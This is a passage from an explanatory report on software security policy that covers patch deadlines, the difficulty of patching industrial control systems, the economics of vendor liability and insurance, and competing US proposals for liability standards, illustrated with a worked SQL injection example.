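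Edwards's other results show how hard it is to separate the effect of a deadline from that of the danger that prompted it. Organisations took about 175 days to fix half of the KEV flaws he tracked, compared with 621 days for other flaws. But KEV flaws are more often critical, and organisations fixed medium-severity flaws at almost the same speed whether or not they were KEV flaws. They generally fixed flaws with shorter deadlines faster, even though most of them had no legal duty to meet those deadlines. They were probably responding to the same danger as CISA, which tended to set one-week deadlines for flaws that criminals were using in ransomware attacks.

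Evidence from regulated industries has a similar weakness. *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026), a study of the most severe flaws, found faster repairs in regulated sectors such as healthcare and telecoms. It presumes, but does not establish, that regulation is the reason. The median repair time overall was 1,668 days, or more than four and a half years.

Nurse likewise found little data on the effect of government orders, such as the one in December 2021 that gave federal agencies six days to deal with Log4j. A better study would follow federal agencies and similar organisations before and after a deadline took effect. BOD 26-04 offers an opportunity to study deadlines because a single changed answer can cut an agency's time from 14 days to three. If CISA gave researchers the dashboard data, they could compare flaws that differ by that one answer.

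None of this evidence reveals much about the control systems inside a power station or waterworks. Bitsight's scans cannot detect machines that are not connected to the internet, which are often the hardest to patch.

### Why control systems are hard to patch

A water company may have no safe time to restart the computer that controls its pumps for a patch. Operators of industrial equipment therefore tend to save patches for planned maintenance, when engineers can stop the machinery and check it afterwards, according to Parsons, writing for the security training organisation SANS. Some plants schedule this maintenance once a year. Water utilities often turn off automatic updates on this equipment for the same reason.

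The patch also needs testing. *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!* (2025), a study of KEV flaws in industrial equipment, reports that patching requires extensive planning, downtime and regression testing, which checks that everything that worked before the patch still works. A small utility may have no spare control system to test on.

The operator may also have to wait for the control system's vendor. If the system runs on Windows, the vendor will often test each Microsoft patch with its own software before approving it, and an operator that installs the patch before then could lose technical support. Safety requirements can also delay patches for controllers that exist only to shut down a plant when, for example, the pressure gets too high. Engineers certify the hardware and software of these controllers together, so changing the software may require a new safety assessment.

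Operators also have good reason to fear a bad update, which can cause the kind of shutdown that security patches are supposed to prevent, as the CrowdStrike outage showed. In 2008 a software update on one computer shut down a reactor at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia for about two days, though nobody was in danger. The computer was on the plant's business network but exchanged data with the control system. When it restarted, it reset some of that data, and the safety system reacted as if the reactor's cooling water level had dropped.

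### Isolation and other safeguards

Operators can reduce the risk from an unpatched flaw by making it harder for attackers to reach. CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* recommends strong passwords, secure remote access and network segmentation. Segmentation divides a network into parts to keep an attacker who breaks into a water company's office computers from reaching the pumps. Operators can often do this without changing the control software.

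Isolating some equipment from other networks protects it more than patching would. Many industrial controllers execute any command they receive without verifying the sender, so an attacker who gets onto the network does not need to exploit a software vulnerability. In December 2015, attackers in Ukraine used stolen passwords to enter control networks and remotely opened circuit breakers, cutting off power to about 225,000 customers. Patches to the control software would probably not have stopped them, but requiring a second login check for remote access might have.

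However, isolation is difficult to maintain. A contractor may leave a remote connection in place after a repair, or an employee may plug in an infected USB stick. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, is believed to have reached an isolated plant on a USB stick. An operator that uses isolation to protect old controllers still has to patch the firewalls and gateways that separate its networks. These devices also have flaws, and they need patches most urgently because they are exposed to the internet.

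Designing a substitute for a patch also takes expertise. A CVE record identifies a flaw but does not explain how to deal with it. According to *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!*, an operator must at least watch the KEV catalogue, check it against vendors' advisories and turn any documented workarounds into a practical plan. A large power company has engineers who can do this, but a town waterworks with a handful of staff may have to hire someone.

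Substitutes are also harder for regulators to check. An automated tool can often report which version of a program a machine is running, but an inspector may have to study a network in detail to judge whether it is properly isolated. A temporary safeguard can also become permanent, because deferred flaws go back into the queue behind newer ones and, as Sistany observes, organisations rarely reconsider them. To prevent this, CIP-007 requires a date in every mitigation plan, but the power company chooses the date and can approve its own extensions.

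## Would liability make software safer, and who should bear the loss?

Liability would give vendors a stronger reason to write secure software and to patch it. But if vendors had to pay for every loss, operators would have less reason to install the patches. Several economists who have modelled the problem therefore favour splitting the cost between vendor and operator, in some cases alongside a minimum security standard. No country has had broad software liability for long enough to measure its effect, so both supporters and opponents rely on theory and on evidence from other products.

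### Why the market undersupplies security

A water company choosing between two control systems can compare their prices and features, but it cannot easily tell which has more undiscovered flaws. Buyers who cannot recognise a secure product will not pay extra for one, so vendors have little reason to make one. Economists call this a lemons market. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024) applies this idea to software, and adds that vendors want to release products quickly while customers want them cheap.

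Vendors also avoid most of the harm that flaws in their software cause. In *Realigning Incentives to Build Better Software*, Biczók, Romanosky and Liu (2025) consider this the main reason commercial software is less safe and secure than other durable goods. In *Information Security and Externalities*, Schneier lists four parties to a typical attack: the vendor, the author of the attack tool, the attacker and the owner of the network. He thinks all four should share liability, but the owner currently bears the entire cost.

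Customers who understood the risk could correct much of this themselves by paying less for insecure software. Kim (2007), in *Essays on Software Market*, models a monopoly vendor whose customers subtract expected losses from what they will pay. A utility that values a program at $1 million a year but expects attacks through it to cost $500,000 will pay at most $500,000. The vendor of insecure software then loses revenue even without liability. Kim found that liability does not always improve security in such a market, but does when customers underestimate the risk.

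Even a well-informed operator may patch too little, because its unpatched machines endanger other people's machines, and an operator that considers only its own losses will ignore that harm. Each hospital that had left Windows unpatched before WannaCry, for example, put others at risk.

### A patch for 1,000 utilities

Suppose 1,000 water utilities use the same control software, and a flaw gives each a 5% chance per year of an attack that costs $10 million. On average, each utility loses $500,000 a year, and together they lose $500 million. The vendor can write a patch for $20 million. Installing it costs each utility $50,000 and removes 80% of the risk.

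If every utility installs the patch, the total cost in the first year falls from $500 million to $170 million. That consists of $20 million to write the patch, $50 million to install it and $100 million in remaining losses. Whether this happens depends on who has to pay for an attack:

| Rule | Does the vendor write the patch? | Do the utilities install it? | Vendor's cost | Utilities' cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
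| No liability | Probably not | There is no patch | $0 | $500 million |
| Full vendor liability | Not if it expects nobody to install it | No | $500 million | $0 |
| Full vendor liability, and the vendor pays for installation | Yes | Yes | $170 million | $0 |
| Vendor liability only until a patch is available | Yes | Yes | $20 million | $150 million |

These figures leave out legal costs and assume that the patch is ready before any attack.

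Without liability, the vendor gains nothing directly from spending $20 million on a patch. It will write one only if it would otherwise lose more than that in future sales, or if the utilities pay for it. The utilities could easily afford to, since each would save $350,000 a year after installation costs and the vendor needs only $20,000 from each. But the vendor could sell them the patch only by telling them that its product was dangerous. The market does not always fail this badly, because many vendors release free patches to protect their reputations.

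Under full liability, the vendor would be willing to spend $20 million on a patch to avoid $400 million in claims. But a utility that expects full compensation saves nothing by installing the patch, which costs it $50,000. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else will pay for the harm. If the utilities do not install the patch, the vendor's $20 million is wasted, so it may not write the patch at all.

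The vendor could get around this by paying the utilities to install the patch. In *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*, the economist Terrence August suggests a price discount for customers who agree to patch. *Market Segmentation and Software Security* (August, Dao and Kim, 2018) considers a related idea, in which vendors sell the right to decide whether to install updates and so could charge more to customers who want to keep it. Either scheme works best when the vendor can check what a customer has installed, which is difficult if the customer's control system isn't connected to the internet.

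Partial compensation can also solve the problem. If the vendor pays a fixed share of each loss, a utility will install the patch as long as its own share of the $400,000 saving is more than $50,000, which means the vendor's share must be below 87.5%. The vendor will write the patch if its share is above 5%, because 5% of $400 million is $20 million. Both will therefore act if the vendor's share is between 5% and 87.5%.

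Victims rarely recover everything, because lawsuits take years and no court can restore a utility's reputation after an attack on its water supply. Moral hazard may therefore be a weak objection when installation is cheap. The objection is stronger for control systems that operators have to shut down to patch. When installation costs $300,000, the utility will install the patch only if the vendor bears less than 25% of the loss.

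Small aircraft provide some evidence that compensation affects how much care owners take. In 1994, Congress barred most lawsuits against the makers of small planes once a plane was 18 years old. The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found in 2012 that planes became less likely to have accidents after that age, and that pilots and owners seemed to take more care. The size of the effect may be different for software, because a pilot's own life is at stake, while a utility's manager mostly risks the utility's money.

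If the vendor is liable only until a patch is available, it has a reason to write one, and each utility has a reason to install it because the utility bears any later loss. A court could achieve much the same result by holding the vendor fully liable but denying compensation to utilities that carelessly failed to install the patch.

However, this rule gives the vendor too little reason to avoid the flaw. Suppose a better design would have prevented it for $60 million. That would have been worthwhile, because the flaw costs at least $170 million even if everyone patches. But if the vendor can release a patch within two weeks, it will pay only about $39 million ($19 million in claims and $20 million for the patch), so it will choose the cheaper design. It also has little reason to make the patch easy to install, since its liability ends when the patch comes out.

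### What the economic models add

The example fixes the number of customers and assumes that one utility's decisions do not affect another's. August and Tunca (2011), in *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?*, drop both assumptions. In their model, the vendor sets a price, users decide whether to buy and whether to patch, and every unpatched user raises the risk for the rest. They compare three policies, which would require the vendor to compensate users for losses from zero-days, pay some or all of their patching costs, or meet a government security standard.

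Making the vendor pay for zero-day losses is close to the rule that ends liability once a patch is available, and August and Tunca found that zero-day liability often works badly. In *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*, August explains that the vendor can reduce its exposure by raising the price so that fewer people use the software. Some vendors invest more in security, but the loss to people who no longer buy the product usually outweighs the benefit. August advises governments against this kind of liability for software whose users put one another at risk.

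In the short run, when the vendor cannot change how secure its software is, August and Tunca found that paying patching costs can help but paying losses does not. Their long-run results, when the vendor can invest in security, depend on how common zero-days are:

| Policy | Zero-days are rare | Zero-days are common |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor pays for zero-day losses | Can increase security investment and overall welfare | Ineffective |
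| Vendor pays for patching | Paying the full cost can be best | Paying part of the cost helps if patching is cheap, but not if it is expensive |
| Government sets a security standard | Can be better than either form of liability | Less effective than sharing patching costs, unless patching is expensive |

Neither form of liability works well in the model when patching is expensive and zero-days are common. This is discouraging for infrastructure, where patching often means stopping machinery.

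*Security Patch Management* (Cavusoglu and colleagues, 2008) models a vendor that chooses how often to release patches and a customer that chooses how often to install them. The two schedules may not match, as when a vendor releases patches every month but a water company installs them only during a yearly shutdown. In the model, sharing patching costs can be enough to bring the schedules together at the best interval for both sides combined. Liability alone can do this only if the schedules already match.

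*The Effect of Liability and Patch Release on Software Security* (Kim, Chen and Mukhopadhyay, 2011) compares liability with patching for a monopoly vendor. It finds that the effect of liability depends heavily on how losses vary between customers. For example, a vendor that sells the same program to a corner shop and a hospital could face very different claims. Patching can improve security and overall welfare however losses vary, as long as patches are cheap to install or develop.

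Lam (2016), in *Attack-Prevention and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity*, distinguishes between a vendor's spending to make attacks less likely to succeed and its spending to find flaws after release so that users can protect themselves. Lam found that a fully liable vendor spends too little on prevention and too much on finding flaws, because it ignores what each new patch costs its users. In the utility example, that cost is the $50 million the utilities spend on installation.

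Lam proposes combining a minimum security standard with partial liability. A regulator can check whether a product resists known attacks before it goes on sale, but cannot easily judge how hard a vendor is looking for unknown flaws. The standard would cover prevention, and liability would encourage the vendor to keep looking for flaws. Lam leaves out prices, so the model does not account for the problem that August and Tunca found with vendors raising them.

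These models show how a policy could backfire, but not how large the effects would be. The models by Lam and by Kim, Chen and Mukhopadhyay also assume a monopoly, whereas many infrastructure vendors have competitors. Kim modeled competition in his thesis and found that a new vendor might voluntarily cover some of its customers' losses if its product was otherwise no better than an established rival's. A monopolist would not do so if its customers understood the risk.

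### Evidence from vendors and other products

Vendors patch faster under pressure. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, studied flaws recorded by CERT/CC and the website SecurityFocus. They found that once a flaw became public, the vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Open-source vendors released patches faster than others.

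Shape of Code (2016), a blog that replotted data from the study covering 2001 to 2003, questions whether publicity speeds up patches, because a simple comparison appears not to show that it does. But such a comparison does not account for how flaws that become public may differ from those that stay private, for example in severity.

More recent figures come from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software and normally publishes them after 90 days. Schneier reports in *Vendors are Fixing Security Flaws Faster* that vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws the team reported in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. Only one flaw in 2021 missed both the deadline and the 14-day grace period. PortSwigger reports that vendors fixed 351 of the 376 flaws Project Zero reported between 2019 and 2021. It also quotes a warning that vendors may treat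 these reports as special cases because they trust the team and know it will publish.

Google's Project Zero now puts pressure on vendors earlier. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team publicly names the vendor and product about a week after reporting a flaw, but keeps the details secret until the usual deadline.

These results are only indirect evidence about liability, because publicity threatens a vendor's reputation rather than its finances. Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012) provide more direct evidence in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, where they found that vendors released patches faster when they faced pressure from legislation. But faster patches do not mean that vendors write better code to begin with, and patches protect nobody until operators install them.

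Supporters of liability often compare software with cars. American road deaths fell from about 5.5 per 100 million miles driven in 1966, when Congress authorised federal safety standards for cars, to fewer than 1.5 in recent years. Carmakers faced both lawsuits and regulation throughout this period. Seat-belt laws, better roads and stricter enforcement against drunk driving also saved lives, so the decline is weak evidence of what liability achieved on its own.

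Car recalls resemble software patches in that many owners never get the free repair the manufacturer must offer. Few people try to sabotage cars, however, so a part that is safe in normal use usually stays safe until it wears out. A program can become dangerous as soon as an attacker discovers a flaw in it.

### Objections and replies

Opponents argue that liability would slow innovation, because vendors would test products for longer and drop risky features. Supporters reply that some delay is worthwhile if it prevents larger losses. In a 1993 study of American manufacturers, the economists W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that higher liability costs went with more spending on product research when those costs were low or moderate, but with less when they were very high. If the same is true of software, a limit on liability could avoid much of the damage to innovation.

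Liability would probably raise prices too. In the utility example, a vendor that paid for everything would need an extra $170,000 a year from each customer to break even. Each utility would still be better off, because it would no longer lose an average of $500,000 a year to attacks. But if every utility were charged the same price, those with little to lose would pay for protection that mostly benefited others.

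Liability may raise prices without making software safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies that build products on another company's AI model. In one case, making the AI provider liable raises its fees but changes nobody's profits or investment in safety. A software vendor might similarly find it easier to charge customers for expected claims than to prevent them. Competition would limit this if a vendor with safer products could charge less.

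Small vendors have a stronger objection to liability than large ones. Microsoft can spread the cost of lawyers, insurance and security reviews over many customers, but a ten-person company that makes software for sewage pumps cannot, and one claim could bankrupt it. Lawmakers could exempt small vendors, but attackers can do serious damage through a small company's product, and large vendors could move risky products into small subsidiaries. A liability cap linked to revenue would preserve some incentive to make software safer while reducing the risk of bankruptcy, but victims would bear any losses above the cap.

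Vendors also object to paying for crimes that other people commit. The attacker is more to blame, but victims can seldom make him pay, and the vendor is often better placed to prevent the attack. Governments can also pursue attackers or help users protect themselves. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) cites research by Png and Wang showing that which approach reduces losses more depends on the circumstances. Governments can do either and still make a careless vendor pay part of the loss.

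A related objection is that no one can write flawless software. Lawfare's *Bad Code* argues that this difficulty is a reason for liability, because a vendor that bears none of the losses will be tempted to neglect security when it is difficult and expensive. The objection is stronger against a rule that makes vendors pay for every flaw than against one that penalises only carelessness, but the second rule would require courts to decide what counts as reasonable care.

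The legal scholars A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in 2010 that for every dollar American product liability victims receive, another probably goes to legal and administrative costs. If the same ratio applied to the utilities' remaining $100 million in losses, the benefit of full liability with paid installation would fall from $330 million to $230 million, which is still substantial. The legal costs would be harder to justify for a flaw that did less damage.

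Polinsky and Shavell also argue that makers of widely sold products already have good reasons to make them safe, because regulators watch these companies and customers avoid products with a bad reputation. That argument is weaker for software, since customers often cannot tell how secure it is and much infrastructure software faces little regulation. The Washington Legal Foundation (2004), which generally opposes expanding liability, doubts that lawsuits reliably improve products and notes that software developers already face some liability. The slow progress and small settlements in the MOVEit cases partly support its doubts about lawsuits.

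### Insurance

Insurance could help vendors pay liability claims, but it could also weaken their incentive to make software safer. Many vendors buy policies that cover mistakes in their products and services. Woods (2024), in *Software Liability and Insurance*, warns that an insured vendor may pass the cost of claims to its insurer without improving its software. An insurer can counter this by charging careless vendors more, if it can identify them.

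Operators' insurance creates a similar problem. In one of Kim's models, customers can buy full insurance against attacks for less than they would otherwise expect to lose, so the monopoly vendor spends nothing on security. This extreme result depends on insurance costing the same however insecure the software is. If insurers charged more to customers of insecure products, those customers would have a reason to buy more secure ones.

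Insurers could also recover money from vendors by suing in a customer's place, which lawyers call subrogation. Woods describes an insurer's attempt to recover a $2 million ransom and $375,000 in expenses from the file-transfer vendor Accellion. Accellion argued that its contract limited its liability to about $42,000 in fees, and the two companies settled without any payment.

Woods recommends banning contract terms that stop insurers from suing vendors. He also wants courts to ignore a victim's insurance when they set damages. Otherwise, a vendor would owe less just because its customer had bought insurance. The insurer would receive some or all of the award so that the customer was not paid twice. Woods works part-time for Coalition, a cyber insurer, and insurers would benefit from these changes. But his reasoning does not depend on who benefits, since careless vendors need to be deterred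 whether or not their customers are insured.

Insurers could also help show that a product was riskier than others, because they can compare its users with customers who used something else. A group of victims who all used the same product cannot easily make that comparison. If one vendor's customers were three times as likely to make a claim, a court might hold that vendor responsible for two-thirds of their losses. Woods cautions that this would be naive, because those customers may also have weaker security in other ways.

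The hardest losses to insure are those that strike many customers at once. If attacks on the 1,000 utilities were independent, about 50 utilities would be hit in a typical year, and total losses would usually be close to $500 million, which an insurer could plan for. If instead a single exploit had a 5% chance each year of hitting every utility at once, the average annual loss would be the same, but losses would reach $10 billion in a year when it happened.

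BIS, an organisation of central banks, notes that accidental outages can also cause such widespread losses. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry research group, reports that uncertainty about these losses makes insurers reluctant to offer cover, and that some extreme risks may remain uninsurable. Many cyber losses are already uninsured. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that supports government reinsurance, cites an older estimate that cyber incidents cost the US economy between $57 billion and $109 billion a year. American insurance claims for them came to only about $3 billion in 2023, according to FDD.

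Liability cannot solve this problem alone, because a vendor cannot pay more than it has. If the utilities' vendor is worth $1 billion, a $10 billion judgment will bankrupt it and leave most of the losses unpaid. The threat of that judgment will also not deter the vendor enough. A 5% annual chance of losing $1 billion costs it an average of $50 million a year, so over a single year it would not find it worth spending $60 million on the safer design.

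One possible model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers nuclear accidents in the United States. Nuclear plant operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund if the damage from an accident exceeds their coverage, and the act limits their total liability. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a federal scheme like this for catastrophic AI losses that private insurers cannot absorb. A similar scheme for software would keep one disaster from bankrupting vendors and insurers, but taxpayers could end up subsidising insecure products. The government could reduce that risk by covering only vendors that met a security standard and by making them pay the first part of any loss.

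## What would a software maker have to do to avoid liability?

No software is free of flaws, so a liability law has to define how much care a vendor must take. American proposals, none of which Congress has adopted, do this in four main ways. A vendor could avoid liability by following secure development practices, by keeping certain well-known defects out of its products, by patching the flaws it knows about, or by eliminating whole classes of flaw before a deadline.

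### The 2023 strategy and what became of it

In its National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023, the Biden administration proposed to shift liability to companies that fail to take "reasonable precautions" to secure their software. It wanted a law that would stop vendors with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract and set higher standards of care for software in high-risk settings. The law would also shield companies from liability if they met stated standards, a protection known as a safe harbour. The administration planned to draw on the Secure Software Development Framework, a set of recommended practices from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to define those standards.

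The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a group of lawmakers and outside experts that Congress set up, had already recommended a form of software liability in 2020. According to The Record's *The struggle for software liability*, the government adopted roughly 80% of the commission's 82 recommendations, but not this one.

The Biden administration never produced a bill either. The Office of the National Cyber Director led the work. It held a symposium with legal experts in April 2024 and then met software companies, developers and lawyers. It expected to keep gathering views until March 2025, but Biden left office before then. The main difficulty was the standard of care. Legal experts urged the office to let victims sue and have courts decide what was reasonable, while officials leaned towards having a regulator write the standard. They also had to consider which harms should count and whether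 victims should have to sue as a group. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told The Record that the White House was too willing to defer to industry, which opposed the idea.

President Trump's cyber strategy, published in March 2026, does not take up Biden's proposal. It focuses on reducing the burden of cyber regulation, and its brief reference to liability includes no new duty for vendors. The administration has also withdrawn the requirement that federal suppliers attest to secure development.

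Dempsey argued in February 2025 that Trump had his own reasons to act. The government is spending about $5 billion to replace Chinese-made switches in American telephone networks, and that money is wasted if Chinese hackers can get in through flaws in the Western replacements.

### A flaw in a billing system

Suppose a water utility buys a billing program that lets customers look up their bills online. When a customer types in an account number, the program pastes it into a command that retrieves the matching account from the database. An attacker types a number followed by "or 1=1". Since one always equals one, every account matches, and the database returns every customer's details.

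The criminals who attacked MOVEit exploited SQL injection, a type of flaw that lets a database treat what a customer enters as part of a command. Programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which send the command and the customer's entry to the database separately.

The vendor of the billing program trains its programmers, has a colleague review all new code and runs a tool that scans for errors. One programmer still wrote this query the unsafe way, and neither the reviewer nor the tool caught it. The vendor learned of the flaw only when criminals used it to steal customers' records, and released a patch ten days later. The utility spent $2 million dealing with the theft and wants the vendor to pay. For simplicity, we assume that Congress has already removed the licence's liability cap and the economic loss rule, which would normally block the utility's claim.

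### Secure development practices

Under a process standard, the vendor would probably avoid liability. In its framework, NIST asks companies to set security policies, protect their code from tampering, write and check code carefully, and respond to vulnerabilities. The vendor did all of this and still missed the flaw. If the vendor had skipped the review to meet a release date, the utility would have a case, but might still have to show that a reviewer would have noticed the mistake.

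A process standard lets a vendor know before releasing a product whether it has done enough. It also applies to every kind of flaw, including those nobody has thought to list.

But good practices do not guarantee good software. Hamin and colleagues note that Microsoft promotes secure development but has still had severe incidents because of flawed design. Practices are also hard to define strictly. Dempsey notes that the form for federal suppliers committed them to encrypting sensitive data only "to the extent practicable" and to making "a good-faith effort" to keep their code supply chains trustworthy. A vendor would have to be very careless to break such a promise. To prove a breach, the utility would also need the vendor's internal records, and it would have to sue to get them.

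### A list of avoidable defects

Under a product standard, the vendor would have to pay because its program contained a well-known defect that an available technique would have prevented. Its training and reviews would not matter. The utility could prove its case by having an expert examine the program.

Dempsey prefers this approach and suggests starting with government purchases. A vendor would attest that its product does not put users' input into database or operating system commands, use default passwords or contain known exploited vulnerabilities, including in open-source components. It would also attest that the product supports multi-factor authentication and can record evidence of a break-in. Much of this comes from a list of bad practices that CISA has already published. If the product had a listed weakness that an existing technique could have eliminated, the vendor would be liable.

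Regulators could impose a similar rule on infrastructure without waiting for Congress. Dempsey proposes that, after a transition period, the Transportation Security Administration forbid pipeline and railway operators to buy new products with avoidable flaws of this kind. The rule would bind only the operators, but vendors would have to avoid such flaws to keep them as customers.

The best argument for a list is that vendors keep making the same mistakes. MITRE publishes an annual ranking of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses, and Dempsey reports that 15 weaknesses appeared in every ranking from 2019 to 2023. SQL injection ranked third in 2024.

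For a listed defect, a product standard comes close to strict liability, so a vendor could fairly object that it is paying for one mistake in perhaps a million lines of code. Such liability still seems acceptable for SQL injection because prevention is cheap. A vendor can forbid unsafe queries throughout its code and have a tool reject any that a programmer writes, so prevention does not depend on every programmer always being careful.

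A list limited to defects with a reliable cure would leave out many serious flaws, however. Suppose a customer could see a neighbour's bill by changing the account number in the web address, because the program never checked whether the account was theirs. No single technique prevents this mistake everywhere, since each page needs the right check. The list would therefore omit it, and the vendor would owe nothing however careless it had been.

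### Known flaws left unpatched

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's *CSC Legislative Proposals* (2022) includes a proposal to "Establish Liability for Final Goods Assemblers", the companies that put finished products on the market. The commission wanted to hold these companies liable for attacks that used flaws they knew about when they shipped the product, or learned about later and did not fix within a reasonable time. A vendor could therefore avoid liability by patching promptly.

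Our billing vendor would owe nothing under this rule, because it did not know about the flaw before the attack and released a patch ten days later. If a researcher had reported the flaw six months before the attack and the vendor had ignored the report, it would probably have to pay the full $2 million.

This approach lets victims enforce the duty to supply patches. It is also the easiest of the four for vendors to accept, since few would defend leaving a known flaw open for months. But it gives them little reason to avoid flaws in the first place. Ending a vendor's liability once it releases a patch has the same weakness. Dempsey told The Record that vendors, like carmakers, must bear some liability for flaws that are not yet known but that reasonable coding practices would have avoided.

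The rule could discourage vendors from looking for flaws. If it covers only flaws the vendor actually knew about, a company with no security team and no address for reports faces less risk of liability than one that tests its products thoroughly. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by treating a flaw as known once somebody has tried to report it or it has a CVE number. Under that definition, a vendor that shipped an old copy of Log4j in 2023 could not have claimed ignorance.

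### A deadline for whole classes of flaw

The Record describes another option, which is to set a deadline for vendors to adopt practices that eliminate an entire category of flaw. A vendor that missed the deadline would be liable for the harm that followed.

Suppose Congress passed such a law in 2027 and gave vendors until 2030 to eliminate SQL injection. The utility would recover nothing if the attack on the billing system happened in 2028, but the vendor would have to pay if it happened in 2031, after having three years to find and replace its unsafe queries. The delay is hard on early victims, but it lets vendors repair old code in an orderly way and add the cost to their prices.

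Deadlines are harder to set for memory-safety flaws, which let an attacker read or change parts of a computer's memory that should be inaccessible. These flaws arise mostly in older programming languages such as C and C++, which rely on the programmer to manage memory correctly. According to Dempsey, Google estimated in 2024 that 75% of the vulnerabilities used in zero-day exploits were memory-safety flaws. Newer languages such as Rust prevent most of these flaws. Google put 1.5 million lines of Rust into Android 13 and found no memory-safety flaws in them.

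But Google also has hundreds of millions of lines of C and C++ in use, and researchers there and at Apple concluded that rewriting old code on that scale was impractical. AI coding tools have improved much since then, so that conclusion may be out of date. Until somebody shows that it is, lawmakers could apply the deadline only to new products and require partial protection for old ones, such as sandboxing, which confines each part of a program so that a flaw in one part cannot damage the rest. The deadline would then not cover much of the software that runs infrastructure, because utilities keep it for decades.

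### Dempsey's combination and Graham's objection

In a 2024 paper for Lawfare, Dempsey proposed a product standard for liability, with a safe harbour based on the vendor's development process. The lowest tier of the product standard is a floor, a list of defects that no product should have. A vendor whose product had any of these defects would be liable, however good its practices. For more complex flaws, a court would ask whether the product's design was defective, much as it would for a car. But a vendor that had followed robust development practices could use the safe harbour to avoid liability for these complex flaws.

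The billing vendor would be liable for the SQL injection flaw because the flaw falls below the minimum standard. If the program had instead let customers see each other's bills, the vendor would probably not be liable, because it had trained its staff and reviewed its code. A competitor that had the same flaw but had done neither would have to defend its design in court.

Robert Graham, a security researcher, objects that flaws such as SQL injection are less clear-cut than they look. Examples that support him are easy to find. Suppose the billing program lets the utility's staff sort a report by any column. A parameterised query can carry a value such as an account number, but not a column name, so the programmer has to put the chosen name into the command itself. This is safe if the program first checks the name against a list of permitted ones. A rule against any user input in database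 commands would prohibit even this safe version, while a rule against "unsafe" input would leave a court to decide what is safe. Some programs deliberately let analysts write their own database commands. The flaw might also be in a report that a contractor added for the utility and the vendor had never seen.

These cases show that a list needs careful definitions and that some lawsuits will still need expert witnesses. They are no defense for the billing vendor, whose program inserted into a command whatever a stranger typed. Dempsey's test also allows for hard cases, because liability depends on whether the vendor had an available technique that would have removed the weakness. Juries already decide similar questions about the design of ordinary products.

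The designs would treat the vendor as follows:

| Standard | SQL injection that the vendor did not know about | SQL injection that the vendor ignored for six months | Unknown flaw that shows customers each other's bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure development practices | Probably not liable | Liable, if the practices include handling reports | Probably not liable |
| List of avoidable defects | Liable | Liable | Not liable |
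| Known flaws left unpatched | Not liable | Liable | Not liable |
| Deadline of 2030 for SQL injection | Liable only after the deadline | Liable only after the deadline | Not liable |
| Dempsey's combination | Liable | Liable | Not liable if it followed good practices |

### What a safe harbour can cost

A safe harbour gives vendors certainty, but it also removes the legal incentive to do more than it requires. Hamin and colleagues therefore call it a "ceiling" on liability. Under a floor, a court can still find a vendor careless for something its requirements do not mention.

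The difference matters most when a whole industry is behind. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost the barges they were towing in a storm. Neither had a working radio to pick up the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but a federal appeals court held the owner responsible, reasoning that an entire trade can be too slow to adopt a useful device. A safe harbour that protected anyone who followed common practice would have saved the tug owner. A safe harbour for software would therefore need regular updates from someone other than the vendors it protects.

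Several American states already have safe harbours for cybersecurity. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a business that suffers a data breach has a defence against negligence and similar claims if it followed a recognised security framework such as NIST's. The law is designed for organisations that hold personal data, so it could protect the water utility when its customers sue over the stolen records, but it would do little for the vendor of the billing program.

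Industry groups could check compliance, as they do under a federal law on children's privacy. That law lets them write their own rules and certify companies that follow them, provided that the Federal Trade Commission approves the rules first. Outside certification is more reliable than a vendor's own word, but the certifier may be lenient if the companies it checks are also its customers.

### How the literature divides

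Hamin and colleagues examined 123 articles on software liability, published between 1967 and 2023, and recorded whether each endorsed, criticised or merely mentioned various design choices. Of the 47 articles that mentioned secure development standards, 34 endorsed them. Only 19 articles discussed how a vendor should handle or disclose vulnerabilities, although the Solarium Commission's approach is based on this.

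These articles have argued far more about legal theory. Product liability came up in 97 of them and negligence in 95. Of the 86 that discussed both, only seven endorsed both. Product liability had more supporters and more opponents than negligence, and neither theory has become dominant over time.

There is little agreement on whether a vendor should still pay when its customer ignored a patch, a question that would decide many real cases. Of the 40 articles that mentioned taking the customer's behaviour into account, only nine endorsed it, two criticised it, and 29 took no clear position.

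The articles also proposed different goals for liability. Compensating victims was a goal in 56 and improving vendors' behaviour in 41, including 25 that endorsed both. Articles aimed at compensation tended to support strict product liability, since a victim's losses are the same whether or not the vendor was careful. Those aimed at better behaviour were more likely to support development standards and enforcement by a federal agency. In the billing example, for instance, a process standard might make the vendor review its code more carefully, but it would leave the utility with a $2 million bill.

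These counts are a rough guide to the debate. Hamin and colleagues chose articles by keyword search and expert judgment, and caution that the results do not represent the whole field. Some of their comparisons also seem to use the wrong total. They report that 16 of the 41 articles that sought better behaviour endorsed product liability, compared with 13 of 130 others. Those groups add up to 171, the number of articles they had before discarding irrelevant or unavailable ones. With the correct total of 123, the second figure would be 13 of 82, and the gap would be 39% to 16% rather than 39% to 10%, which is still large.

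### The Telecommunications Cybersecurity and Resilience Act

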